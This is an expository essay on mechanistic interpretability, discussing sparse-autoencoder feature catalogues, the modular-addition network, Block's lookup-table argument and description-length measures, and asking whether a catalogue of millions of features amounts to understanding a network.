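# Whether a catalogue of millions of sparse features amounts to understanding a neural network

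## How millions of features are read out of a network

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain, in terms people can follow, what a trained neural network computes. Since 2023 one of its main products has been the feature catalogue, a list of millions of patterns inside a network, many of them with labels such as "Golden Gate Bridge" or "errors in computer code". Only a few hundred of these patterns are present on any one piece of text, so a person can describe fairly briefly what the network represents there. Whether having such a list amounts to understanding the network is an open question, and the answer depends partly on how researchers make the lists and how much the lists leave out.

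### Neurons and superposition

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how it continues. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new numbers from the old ones by multiplying, adding and applying a simple non-linear function. Training sets the multipliers, called weights, and they stay fixed afterwards. The numbers the network computes along the way are called activations, and they change with the token and its context. If a network distinguishes a passage about San Francisco from one about Chicago, some of its activations must differ between the two.

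Each position in the list of activations is a neuron, and the obvious approach is to examine them one at a time. A researcher can collect the texts that raise a neuron's activation and see what they have in common. This sometimes works, but often the texts have nothing in common. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages that browsers send to web servers) and Korean text. In an older image-recognition network, one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

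The usual explanation is geometric. A list of *d* numbers marks a point in a *d*-dimensional space, and a concept may correspond to a direction in that space, meaning a fixed set of proportions among the numbers. At most *d* directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but if the angles can be off by a few degrees, many more directions fit, and their number grows very fast with *d*. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions by giving each concept its own nearly perpendicular direction.

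Directions that are only nearly perpendicular interfere with each other. If two directions overlap by 5 percent, a concept active at strength 1 along the first adds 0.05 of noise along the second. That noise is harmless when five concepts are active, but with several hundred it can add up to something as large as a real signal. So the scheme works only if few of the many concepts are present at once. This is roughly true of text, since a paragraph about the immune system rarely mentions suspension bridges.

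Superposition would also explain the muddled neurons, because each neuron takes part in many directions. For example, Bricken and colleagues found a direction that tracks Arabic script, which makes up 0.13 percent of the training text but 81 percent of the tokens on which the direction is active. At least 27 neurons contribute appreciably to this direction. The researchers also searched for neurons with Arabic among their top 20 examples and found only one, which had a single Arabic example.

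Small artificial networks exhibit superposition in experiments designed to show it, but the evidence for the hypothesis in large networks is less direct. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's follow-up study, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) call the theory pragmatically useful but concede that it "still isn't that tested". They also think it quite plausible that some concepts occupy higher-dimensional shapes instead of single directions.

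Bricken and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by training networks whose neurons each respond to only one thing, but they gave this up because a neuron that responds to several things can give better predictions. Imagine a network with a single on-off neuron and four equally common contexts, A, B, C and D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron switches on for A alone, the network predicts perfectly after A but has to split its prediction evenly among three tokens the rest of the time. Its average loss (the measure of prediction error that training drives down) is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron switches on for both A and B, the network always splits its prediction between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Because the loss is lower, training will tend to produce the neuron that responds to both.

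### The sparse autoencoder

The remaining option was to leave the network unchanged and train a second, much simpler network to separate the directions. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. A sparse autoencoder must do so by combining a small number of features from a large set.

Take the activations on one token, a list *x* of *d* numbers. The encoder computes one score for every entry in the catalogue: for entry *i* it multiplies *x* by a set of weights *e<sub>i</sub>*, adds a constant *c<sub>i</sub>*, and replaces any negative result with zero. Nearly all the scores come out as zero. The entries that don't are the active features. The decoder stores one direction *w<sub>i</sub>* per entry. It stretches each active direction by its score, adds them up together with a fixed offset *b*, and so arrives at a reconstruction *x̂* of the original activations:

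$$f_i(x)=\max(0,\; e_i\cdot x+c_i) \qquad\qquad \hat{x}=b+\sum_{i=1}^{D} f_i(x)\,w_i$$

Here *D* is the catalogue size, the total number of features. Training adjusts all the weights and constants, over billions of sampled activations, to bring down a loss with two parts. In the version that Templeton and colleagues used, it is the average over all samples of

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{D} f_i(x)\,\|w_i\|$$

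The first part is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the total strength of the active features, weighted by λ. With λ at zero, the autoencoder would use as many features as helped reduce the error, while a very high λ would make it switch nearly all of them off and reconstruct badly. The penalty multiplies each feature's score by the length of *w<sub>i</sub>* because training could otherwise shrink every score, lengthen every direction to compensate, and get the same reconstruction with almost no penalty.

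Researchers want to limit the active count, or L0, which is the number of features that are non-zero on a token. This count changes in whole steps, so it gives the training procedure no slope to follow, and researchers penalize the strength of the features instead. That penalty also weakens features that should be strongly active. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) dropped the penalty and used reconstruction error alone as the loss. Their encoder keeps the *k* highest scores and sets the rest to zero, so they set the active count directly by choosing *k*.

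Neither loss includes a penalty for *D*. An extra entry adds nothing to the loss on inputs where it is inactive, and a longer list offers more directions to choose from, so a lower error is easier to reach as the catalogue grows. For this reason, Gao and colleagues say that comparing errors across catalogues of different sizes isn't fair.

### Labels

Training yields a numbered list of directions without names. Someone has to work out, for example, that entry 31,164,353 in the largest catalogue for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet stands for the Golden Gate Bridge. People can't label millions of entries by hand, so researchers use another language model. They show it passages on which a feature is active and ask for a short label describing what activates the feature. To score the label, they give a model only the label and some new passages, and have it predict how active the feature will be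 on each. The closer the predictions are to the true activations, the better the label. Templeton and colleagues used Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, to write and score labels for 100 random features and 100 random neurons, and the labels for features scored much higher.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* also examined four features more closely, chosen because their meaning was easy to state. Opus graded about a thousand examples for each feature by how well the text fitted the label. The fit was almost always good where the feature was strongly active, and worse where it was weakly active. The Golden Gate feature, for instance, was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks. When the researchers forced that feature to ten times its highest observed value, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. For these four features, the labels seem to describe correctly both when the feature is active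 and what it does, but four easy cases are weak evidence about the millions of others.

These scores can overstate how well a label describes a feature. Gao and colleagues discuss a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" scores highly for it, although the label also fits many passages where the feature is inactive. The scoring method gives a label credit for covering the cases where the feature is active but penalizes false positives too little. Gao and colleagues expect this problem to get worse in larger catalogues, whose features are rarer and more specific. A stricter test would check each label against ordinary text, token by token, but this is expensive. Bricken and colleagues estimated that, at 2023 prices, simulating 100,000 features from their labels over one passage of 4,096 tokens would have cost between $12,500 and $25,000.

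OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), the company's plain-language summary of its results, lists as its first limitation that many of the features are hard to interpret, often because they activate with no clear pattern.

### From 512 entries to 34 million

Anthropic's 2023 catalogues described a network with one layer of attention and one layer of 512 neurons, about the simplest language model that needed such a method. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion samples of the neurons' activations. To measure how much of the layer a catalogue captured, they replaced the true activations with the reconstruction and compared the damage to the network's predictions with the damage from setting the layer to zero. The reconstruction from 4,096 features did 21 percent as much damage, and the one from 131,072 features did 5.5 percent.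 Thirty-two times as many features therefore removed about three quarters of the remaining damage, and they expected each further gain to need more features than the last.

Eight months later, Templeton and colleagues from the same group published three catalogues for Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained the catalogues, of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features, on activations from halfway through the network. In all three, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations.

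OpenAI's catalogue for GPT-4 followed within weeks. It has 16 million features, was trained on 40 billion tokens, and covers a layer five-sixths of the way through the network. The peer-reviewed version of the study, by Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), plots smaller test catalogues for GPT-4 with active counts between 32 and 512, and fits a formula for the unexplained share based on active count and catalogue size. For 16 million features, the formula gives an unexplained share of about 30 percent with 32 active and about 23 percent with 128 active. These figures are extrapolations well beyond the catalogue sizes used to fit the formula. The real figure would be somewhat higher at the same active count, because the formula describes fully trained autoencoders and the researchers ran out of computing power before the large one had converged.

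The substitution test by Gao and colleagues is more informative because it measures the loss in terms of what GPT-4 can do. With the reconstruction in place of the true activations, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing budget. The same catalogue scores 98.2 percent on the older measure, which compares the damage with that caused by setting the activations to zero. Gao and colleagues distrust that measure because zeroing these activations harms the network so badly that even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison. The one-layer results use the same kind of baseline, but they are probably less inflated because zeroing a single layer of neurons does less harm than zeroing everything computed so far.

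### What has no entry

A catalogue has fewer working features than entries, because some features never activate. Researchers call a feature dead if it isn't active once over 10 million tokens.

| Catalogue | Entries | Dead | Alive, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, smallest | 1,048,576 | 2% | 1 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, middle | 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, largest | 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |
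| GPT-4 | 16 million | 7% | 15 million |

The nominally smaller OpenAI catalogue thus had more live features than Anthropic's largest. Gao and colleagues achieved this mainly by initializing each feature's encoder weights parallel to its decoder direction and by adding a loss term that trains dead features on the error left by the live ones. A feature for something that occurs once in a billion tokens would normally also count as dead under this definition, even if it worked correctly.

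The catalogues are most likely to miss rare concepts. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough when asked, and could list dozens of streets in many of them. Templeton and colleagues prompted it with each borough, took the five most active features, had a model label them, and asked a human judge whether any label picked out that borough. In the largest catalogue, they found features for about 60 percent of the boroughs. They repeated the exercise with chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and found that a concept had an even chance of having its own feature when its frequency in the training text was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. With 12 million live features, that frequency is about once in 12 million tokens. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a catalogue with around a billion live features.

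A network can represent a concept through a combination of features, even if the catalogue has no separate entry for it. Templeton and colleagues note that a feature for "large non-capital city" and one for "in New York state" would together identify New York City. How often the network combines features this way affects how long a complete catalogue would have to be. The team guessed that they had found orders of magnitude fewer features than the model contains, and that finding the rest by the same method, in every layer, would take more computing power than training Claude had. OpenAI estimated that a full map of a leading model might need "billions or trillions of features". Gao and colleagues found that, with the number of active features held fixed, a larger language model needs a longer catalogue to reach the same error. Some of the growth in catalogues, though, comes from old entries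 splitting into narrower ones.

A larger catalogue may not eliminate the reconstruction error either. The formula for GPT-4 has two terms, and only one of them shrinks as the catalogue grows. The other depends only on the number of active features, and with 32 active it leaves about 20 percent of the variance unexplained, however large the catalogue is. The researchers had not expected such a floor and don't fully understand it. They guess that part of the activations has little or no structure for features to capture. The floor may not hold at every size, since it is a term in a curve fitted to a limited range of sizes, and an autoencoder of unlimited size could in principle reconstruct anything.

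In the largest Claude catalogue, an average token has fewer than 300 active features. Reading their labels at one minute each would take less than five hours. Reading the labels of all 12 million live features would take about a hundred working years, and any of those features might be active on the next token. The loss does not penalize making the catalogue longer. Gao and colleagues note that an autoencoder with infinitely many features, only one of them active at a time, could reconstruct every activation perfectly, because it would have a feature for every possible point. They describe this solution as "completely structure-less and uninteresting".

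## Simple on every input and simple as a whole

The solution that Gao and colleagues called structure-less, with one feature for every possible point, describes each input as briefly as any method could. All of its length is in the catalogue. So when someone calls an account of a network simple, they may mean either of two things:

- For every input, there is a short explanation of what the network does on it.
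- There is one short explanation of what the network does on every input.

The two statements differ in the order of "every" and "there is". If |*E*| is the length of an explanation and *s* is the most that counts as short, they are

$$\forall x\,\exists E\,(|E|\le s \text{ and } E \text{ explains } x) \qquad\qquad \exists E\,(|E|\le s \text{ and } \forall x\; E \text{ explains } x)$$

If one short explanation covers every input, then each input has a short explanation. The reverse doesn't hold, just as everyone has a mother but no one is the mother of everyone. If the explanations of *n* inputs have nothing in common, covering all the inputs means listing every explanation, and the list can be *n* times as long as a single explanation.

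The entailment holds only if the limit *s* is the same on both sides. A general rule is often longer than the explanation of one case, just as an account of addition is longer than "2 + 3 = 5". An explanation that is short as a whole may therefore be slightly longer than necessary for any particular input.

A full lookup table is the extreme case of an account that is short on each input but long as a whole. It has one entry for every possible input, and exactly one entry is active at a time. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) describes such a table for GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. For passages of 128 tokens, the table would need 50,257<sup>128</sup> entries, a number with 602 digits. The paper also points out that researchers who only try to reduce the number of active features will drift toward such a table,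 because using fewer active features at the same error usually requires a larger catalogue.

Real catalogues are much less extreme than this. Most live features in the largest Claude catalogue recur in many passages, whereas each row of a full table applies to only one. The catalogue is far shorter than the table, but its 12 million live entries are still too many for a person to take in.

### Addition modulo 113

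For a small enough network, you can write out the table, the rule and something in between. Addition modulo 113 works like a clock with 113 hours. You add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and subtract 113 if the result is 113 or more, so 45 + 90 gives 22. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer (a small version of the kind of network behind today's language models) on 30 percent of them. It eventually got nearly all the other pairs right too.

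One account of this network is a table of its 12,769 outputs. A reader can use it to look up the network's output for any pair of inputs and check whether that output is correct. But the table doesn't show how the network computes its outputs, and it would be equally true of any other network with the same outputs. If the line for 45 and 90 were lost, a reader could recover it from the other lines only by noticing a pattern that isn't written down.

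A list of partial regularities is shorter than the table. Suppose it has one line for each possible first number, such as "if the first number is 45, count up 45 places from the second, going back to 0 after 112". As in the table, exactly one line applies to any pair, but there are only 113 lines, and each is enough to work out 113 answers. Losing a line still leaves a gap until the reader notices that all the lines have the same form and replaces them with one rule, which is to add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the sum is 113 or more.

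That rule is very short and gets the outputs right, but it is a poor description of what happens inside the network. The layer sizes that Nanda and colleagues give imply about 227,000 weights, nearly 18 for every line of the table. They found that the network uses trigonometry, and they found no step in which it subtracts 113.

Imagine the numbers 0 to 112 placed around a circle so that each step of one covers *k*/113 of a full turn. The network uses five such circles, with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On each circle it represents *a* by the horizontal and vertical position of the corresponding point, which are cos(*w<sub>k</sub>a*) and sin(*w<sub>k</sub>a*) with *w<sub>k</sub>* = 2π*k*/113, and it does the same for *b*. It then combines the two positions into the position of *a* + *b*. On the researchers' account, it does so by the standard identities

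$$\cos w_k(a+b)=\cos w_ka\cos w_kb-\sin w_ka\sin w_kb$$
$$\sin w_k(a+b)=\sin w_ka\cos w_kb+\cos w_ka\sin w_kb$$

Finally it gives every candidate answer *c* a score, and its output is the candidate with the highest one:

$$\text{score}(c)\approx\sum_k \alpha_k\cos w_k(a+b-c)$$

If *c* is correct, *a* + *b* − *c* is either 0 or 113, so every angle is a whole number of turns and every cosine is 1. With equal weights α<sub>k</sub>, the correct answer would score 5. For 45 + 90, the correct answer is 22, so the candidate 30 is eight too high. On the circle with *k* = 14, eight steps come to 112/113 of a turn, so the cosine is 0.998, and a network with only this circle could hardly tell 30 from 22. On the circle with *k* = 35, the cosine is −0.990. Over all five circles, 30 scores about 1.4.

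The network produces 113 scores for each of the 12,769 pairs, about 1.44 million numbers in all. Nanda and colleagues fitted the formula with five weights and accounted for 95 percent of the variance in those scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the network's loss much higher, while keeping only those five cut it by 70 percent.

A reader with this rule can predict what such interventions will do, which nobody can work out from the table. The rule also made it possible to follow the network's training. For the first 1,400 passes through the training pairs, the network memorized them without using the five frequencies. Over the next 8,000 passes it came to rely on the frequencies, yet its loss on new pairs stayed high. That loss fell only afterwards, as a penalty on large weights removed the memorized answers. A reader with only a table of the network's answers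 after 9,000 passes would have concluded that it had learned little beyond its training pairs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, treats this kind of experiment as the most complete demonstration of tracking a mechanism before it shows in behaviour, and also notes that the network's two ways of answering seem to compete during training.

The difference in length grows with the size of the problem. A few shared waves can represent the whole addition table, even though addition "looks like a table in input space" (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) trained networks on many moduli and found that the number of frequencies grows with the logarithm of the modulus. Doubling the modulus therefore quadruples the size of the table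 but adds a roughly constant number of frequencies.

### How well the rule has held up

The network has a layer of 512 neurons between the circles and the scores. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) object that Nanda and colleagues described this layer's inputs and outputs but did not explain how it turns one into the other. The best-known short explanation of a network therefore contained a lookup table for this layer, which could only be checked by running the layer on every possible input. Yip and colleagues call this a null interpretation.

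They filled the gap for a similar network that adds modulo 59. Each neuron there has its own phase φ, and the phases are spread almost evenly around the circle. Adding up the neurons' contributions is then close to computing an area by cutting it into thin rectangles, one per neuron. For a frequency *w* the area is

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\max\!\Big(0,\cos\big(\tfrac{w}{2}(a+b)+\phi\big)\Big)\cos(wc+2\phi)\,d\phi=\tfrac{2}{3}\cos w(a+b-c)$$

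which is the score formula again, up to a constant. With this rule, Yip and colleagues could put a limit on the layer's error from its weights alone, without running it on all the pairs.

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that some networks combine the two positions without adding angles. These networks average the two points, which gives a point inside the circle, and use its direction to find the answer. Zhong and colleagues called this method "the pizza" and used "the clock" for the one Nanda and colleagues had described. The pizza method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction. Each circle works for only some pairs, and the others compensate where it fails. In one such network, a single circle gave the right answer for 32.8 percent of pairs, and three together gave it for 91.4 percent.

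Two years later, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, re-examined both kinds of network, including two that Zhong and colleagues had published, and found the same disc-shaped pattern in each. They conclude that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice". Their networks added modulo 59, so this isn't a direct test of the original network, but the architecture is so similar that the result probably carries over. If so, Nanda and colleagues were right about the circles and the scores but wrong about the step that connects them. The field hasn't settled on this reading, and *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) still credits Nanda and colleagues with fully reverse-engineering the algorithm. McCracken and colleagues propose a description that fits both methods, in which each frequency narrows the answer to a group of candidates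 and only the correct answer belongs to every group.

The table could not contain this kind of mistake, because it makes no claim about the inside of the network. A short rule has a greater risk of such mistakes, and it can also lose accuracy. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured this loss for small networks that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Running a network on all 16.8 million inputs proves its true accuracy, 99.92 percent on average. A proof that uses part of the mechanism needs about four million times less computation but guarantees only 95.3 percent. A proof that needs sixteen times less computation than that guarantees 70.2 percent. The shorter proofs required more understanding of the mechanism but guaranteed less, because some of the network looked like noise and a proof has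 to assume that noise does the most harm possible.

Some networks may not follow a single rule. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) examines a transformer trained to multiply modulo a composite number, where the algebra is less regular than for addition. The network appears to divide the inputs into classes and apply a local version of the trigonometric method within each. This explains much of its output. An account of that network would be a list of rules, longer than the rule for addition but much shorter than a lookup table.

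### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block uses a lookup table to argue that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself. He imagines programmers who write down every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party's replies make sense. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. The machine can keep up its side of any conversation, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking. A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour itself shows that it isn't intelligent, and that Block is wrong to appeal to its internal processes.

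Block asks whether the machine thinks, while the question for feature catalogues is whether a person who has the table understands the machine, and the two answers can differ. The addition network computes with circles even if its reader has only a list of 12,769 answers. Block's machine doesn't think, yet anyone can understand from a few sentences how it searches, matches and types. To predict what it will type next, the reader would also need the recorded conversations.

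Size also matters differently in the two cases. Block estimates, on admittedly arbitrary assumptions, that the machine would need 10<sup>1500</sup> conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence. That reply doesn't help with understanding, because a person has to be able to read an account, remember enough of it and use it, which they can't do if it is possible only in principle.

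### The argument in five steps

The case against the catalogue, and against hoping for anything better, goes as follows:

1. Understanding a network as a whole requires an account that is short enough as a whole for a person to grasp and use.
2. The feature catalogue is short only on each input.
3. So the catalogue does not give that understanding.
4. No shorter account exists.
5. So nothing gives that understanding.

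The argument is valid, but its conclusion applies only to the network as a whole. Someone can accept all five steps and still think that 300 labels are enough to understand what a model represented on one prompt. A rival account with half as many entries as the Claude catalogue would make step 4 false, but its six million labels would still be too many to grasp. To avoid the conclusion by rejecting step 4, someone would have to find an account thousands of times shorter than the catalogue.

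Step 1 has some support in Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, who follow the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld in linking comprehension to compression. They say that a good explanation should account for many observations together, beyond how well it accounts for each separately. For observations *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x<sub>n</sub>* and an explanation *E*, they measure this by

$$\log\frac{P(x_1,\dots,x_n\mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_i\mid E)}$$

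This measure can't distinguish the table from the rule for addition. Both give every correct answer a probability of 1, so the fraction is 1 and its logarithm is 0. The difference has to come from simplicity, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi measure in several ways. The table is far longer than the rule if you count its entries or the bits needed to transmit it. But measured by the shortest program that could generate it, the table is simple too, because a few lines of code would print all 12,769 answers. A person who has only the printout doesn't have that code, so step 1 should use the length of the account the person actually has.

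Philosophers who regard understanding as an ability can reject step 1. On their view, a person may understand a network if they can find the right entry whenever they need it, even if they cannot hold the whole list in mind.

One could challenge step 2 if the entries are related. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest arranging features in trees, so that a feature for birds can be active only when one for animals is. A reader could then learn the few broad features at the top and look up the narrower ones as needed. But the paper proposes this as a more efficient code and doesn't show that it makes a large model's catalogue short. One could also argue that the list is long because of the training method, and that a better method would produce a shorter one.

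Researchers who look for mechanisms can deny step 4. Their clearest example is the addition network, which had a short account that nobody could have worked out from its outputs. The example is weak evidence about language models, because Nanda and colleagues say their analysis took a great deal of manual work on a simple task with a single mechanism, and that larger models use many mechanisms. The noise that Gross and colleagues encountered is a reason to take step 4 seriously, and so is the addition network's early training. During its first 1,400 passes, before it used the five frequencies, the shortest account of what it had learned may well have been a list of some 3,800 memorized answers.

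## Counting the length of an explanation in bits

To decide whether one account of a network is thousands of times shorter than another, you need a unit that works for catalogues, formulas and networks alike. The minimum description length principle measures them all in bits. The information theorist Jorma Rissanen proposed it in 1978 as a way to choose between theories that fit the same data. Imagine a sender who has the data and a receiver who doesn't. The sender transmits a theory, followed by whatever else the receiver needs to rebuild the data. The best theory is the one that makes the whole message shortest:

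$$L(\text{theory})+L(\text{data}\mid\text{theory})$$

For addition modulo 113, each answer takes log<sub>2</sub> 113 ≈ 6.8 bits, so the full table of 12,769 answers takes about 87,000 bits. A sender could instead write the rule in 50 characters of 8 bits each, or 400 bits. If a network got some pairs wrong, the sender would add a correction of about 20 bits for each one (13.6 to identify the pair and 6.8 for the answer). With a hundred corrections, the message would still be under 2,500 bits.

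### A catalogue as a code

Ayonrinde and colleagues, in the workshop paper that also describes the lookup table for GPT-2, apply this principle to feature catalogues. Here the data are a network's activations and the catalogue is the theory. For each token, the sender transmits the active features, and the receiver uses the decoder to rebuild the activations to within an agreed error. An active feature takes *B* bits for its strength and log<sub>2</sub> *D* bits for its position in the catalogue, so the message for one token is at most

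$$L_0\,(B+\log_2 D)$$

Enlarging the catalogue raises log<sub>2</sub> *D* but can lower L0, because fewer active features may be needed to reach the same error. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore expect the message to be shortest at some intermediate catalogue size. They propose training several catalogues that meet the same error limit and choosing the one with the shortest message.

One example is a public catalogue of 25,000 features for one layer of GPT-2, with about 65 active on each token. Each active feature takes 7 bits for its strength and 14.6 to identify it, so the total is 65 × (7 + 14.6) = 1,405 bits per token. Sending the layer's 768 activations directly, also at 7 bits each, takes 5,376 bits. The catalogue's total includes bits for the order in which the sender lists the features. The receiver doesn't need the order, and leaving it out would reduce the message to about 1,100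 bits.

The comparison also includes the full lookup table for passages of 128 tokens. Specifying the position of its one active entry takes 128 × log<sub>2</sub> 50,257 ≈ 1,999 bits. The forum version of the paper gives the total as 13,993 bits per token. When a reader asked where this number came from, a co-author replied that they had multiplied 1,999 by the 7 bits for the strength. But the formula adds these two numbers, which gives 2,006. The co-author noted that even 1,999 is more than the catalogue's 1,405. With the corrected total, however, the catalogue's advantage over the table shrinks from a factor of ten to a factor of 1.4, and the table takes fewer bits than the raw activations instead of more.

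Even the smaller advantage depends on an inefficient way of numbering the passages. GPT-2 reads from left to right, so its activations on the tenth token depend on only the first ten tokens. If the sender states the token's position and numbers only the text up to that point, the average falls to about 1,014 bits, which is less than the catalogue needs. Giving shorter numbers to more likely passages would reduce the average further.

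The saving over raw activations is more reliable. Ayonrinde and colleagues warn that this comparison is somewhat unfair too, because the catalogue captures only 93 percent of the variance, while the other two codes lose no information. But the figures don't show that a catalogue is better than a lookup table, because the obvious objection to the table is its size, and the formula includes size only as a logarithm.

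### Sending the catalogue itself

The receiver can't decode anything without the catalogue, so a complete count has to include its bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues leave them out because the sender transmits the catalogue only once, and over enough tokens it adds a negligible number of bits per token. They call this the large data regime.

The missing term is the size of the catalogue itself. For GPT-2, the catalogue stores 25,000 directions of 768 numbers each, or 19.2 million numbers. At 8 bits each (one more than before, because these numbers can be negative), that is 153.6 million bits. The catalogue saves 3,971 bits per token compared with raw activations, so the savings exceed its size after about 38,700 tokens, roughly the length of a novella. Spread over a billion tokens, it adds 0.15 bits per token. The assumption is therefore reasonable for ordinary catalogues when the only concern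 is communication. It fails for the lookup table, whose number of entries has 602 digits, because no amount of text could save enough bits to offset storing them.

Repeated use doesn't help a person the way it helps a computer, which can store 19.2 million numbers once and use them indefinitely. A person who reads 25,000 labels once will have forgotten most of them by the end. The large data regime leaves out the part of the length that the first step of the argument against catalogues concerns.

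The catalogue is also long compared with the network. One layer of GPT-2 has about 7.1 million weights, so the catalogue uses 2.7 numbers for every weight in the layer. This ratio somewhat overstates the catalogue's relative length, because the activations it describes also depend on all the earlier layers. But catalogues for all twelve layers would contain 230 million numbers, while this version of GPT-2 has only about 124 million weights. Those catalogues would describe what the network represents at each stage, but not how it gets from one stage to the next.

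At ten tokens per label, all 25,000 labels take less than 4 million bits, about a fortieth as much as the directions. A person who has only the labels can read what a feature stands for but can't rebuild the activations.

The formula includes only the logarithm of *D*, so making the catalogue much longer adds relatively little to the message. The smallest Claude 3 Sonnet catalogue has 2<sup>20</sup> entries and the largest has 2<sup>25</sup>, which is 32 times as many. With 300 active features and 7 bits per strength, the limit rises by less than a fifth, from 8,100 bits per token to 9,600. If the larger catalogue could reach the same error with 250 active features, its message would be shorter than the smaller one's.

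Other researchers who use this principle do count the bits needed to store the list. *Skill Reuse as Compression in Agentic RL* (2026) looks for sequences of skills that recur when an AI agent succeeds at its tasks, and counts the bits needed to store each one. It spreads those bits over one batch of successful attempts, so the share per attempt stays noticeable.

Training can also penalize the length of the catalogue. Zhao, Tang and Li (2026), in *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning*, add a third term to the usual reconstruction error and sparsity penalty. This term sums the highest score each entry reaches anywhere in the data, so an unused entry adds nothing. In their tests on small patches of photographs, with 128 entries available, the method concentrated on fewer of them than the ordinary penalty did. They also prove that, under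 certain conditions, the method drops entries that are only weakly or occasionally active, which they regard as probably noise. That may be right for image patches, but in a language model a rarely active entry may represent a London borough. A penalty strong enough to make the catalogue short could remove many of the rare concepts that researchers built larger catalogues to find.

### Features that make sense separately

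GPT-2 itself provides a much shorter code for its activations than any catalogue does, so by length alone it is the best account of them. The sender transmits the text at 15.6 bits per token, and the receiver runs GPT-2 on it to reproduce the activations. The receiver first needs the 124 million weights, but even with these included at 8 bits each, the total message is shorter than the catalogue's after about 600,000 tokens.

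Ayonrinde and colleagues say that compression isn't enough to make an explanation understandable, and they add a requirement that rules out codes of this kind. They call it independent additivity. Suppose *z<sub>i</sub>* is the activation of feature *i* and *e* is the explanation given for it. The explanation of all the features together must then be the sum of the separate explanations:

$$e(z_1,\dots,z_D)=\sum_{i=1}^{D}e(z_i)$$

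The meaning of "sum" depends on the kind of explanation. For activations it means adding lists of numbers, and for descriptions in words it can mean placing adjectives side by side, as in "big blue bouncy ball". A sparse autoencoder's decoder meets the requirement because it adds up the active directions, but GPT-2 used as a decoder does not, because what each token contributes depends on the tokens before it.

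The argument for requiring independent additivity is that people can hold only a few ideas in mind at once. Learning what features mean in combination would be hopeless, because a catalogue of 25,000 features contains 312 million pairs and 2<sup>25,000</sup> possible combinations. With independent additivity, a reader can learn each of the 25,000 features separately, but a language model with 12 million live features would still require learning 12 million of them.

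The requirement applies to how the decoder rebuilds the activations. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest that it also lets a researcher change one feature and understand the effect without considering the others. This is true of the reconstruction, but the network's later layers aren't additive, so the effect on its output may still depend on which other features are active.

### When splitting a feature pays

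Independent additivity also affects how to measure length, because it means adding up the cost of each feature separately. If a feature is either on or off, and is on with probability *p*, sending its state takes on average

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This is less than one bit unless *p* is one half, because a good code uses short messages for the likelier state. Ayonrinde and colleagues use this measure to show that fewer active features don't always mean a shorter message.

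Suppose a network represents two concepts, A and B, each present on 10 percent of inputs. A catalogue could have one entry for each concept. Or it could have three entries, for A alone, B alone and both together, so that at most one is active at a time. The three-entry version is a small case of feature splitting, which researchers also observe in real catalogues. Both catalogues rebuild the activations equally well.

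| How often A and B occur together | Active count, two entries | Active count, three entries | Bits, two entries | Bits, three entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 9% | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.938 | 0.598 |

Splitting lowers the active count in both rows, so a method that only minimizes this count will always split. But splitting shortens the message only when A and B occur together in more than about 2.5 percent of inputs, which at these frequencies is two and a half times the rate expected by chance. Ayonrinde and colleagues conclude that researchers can use description length to decide when a combination should have its own entry.

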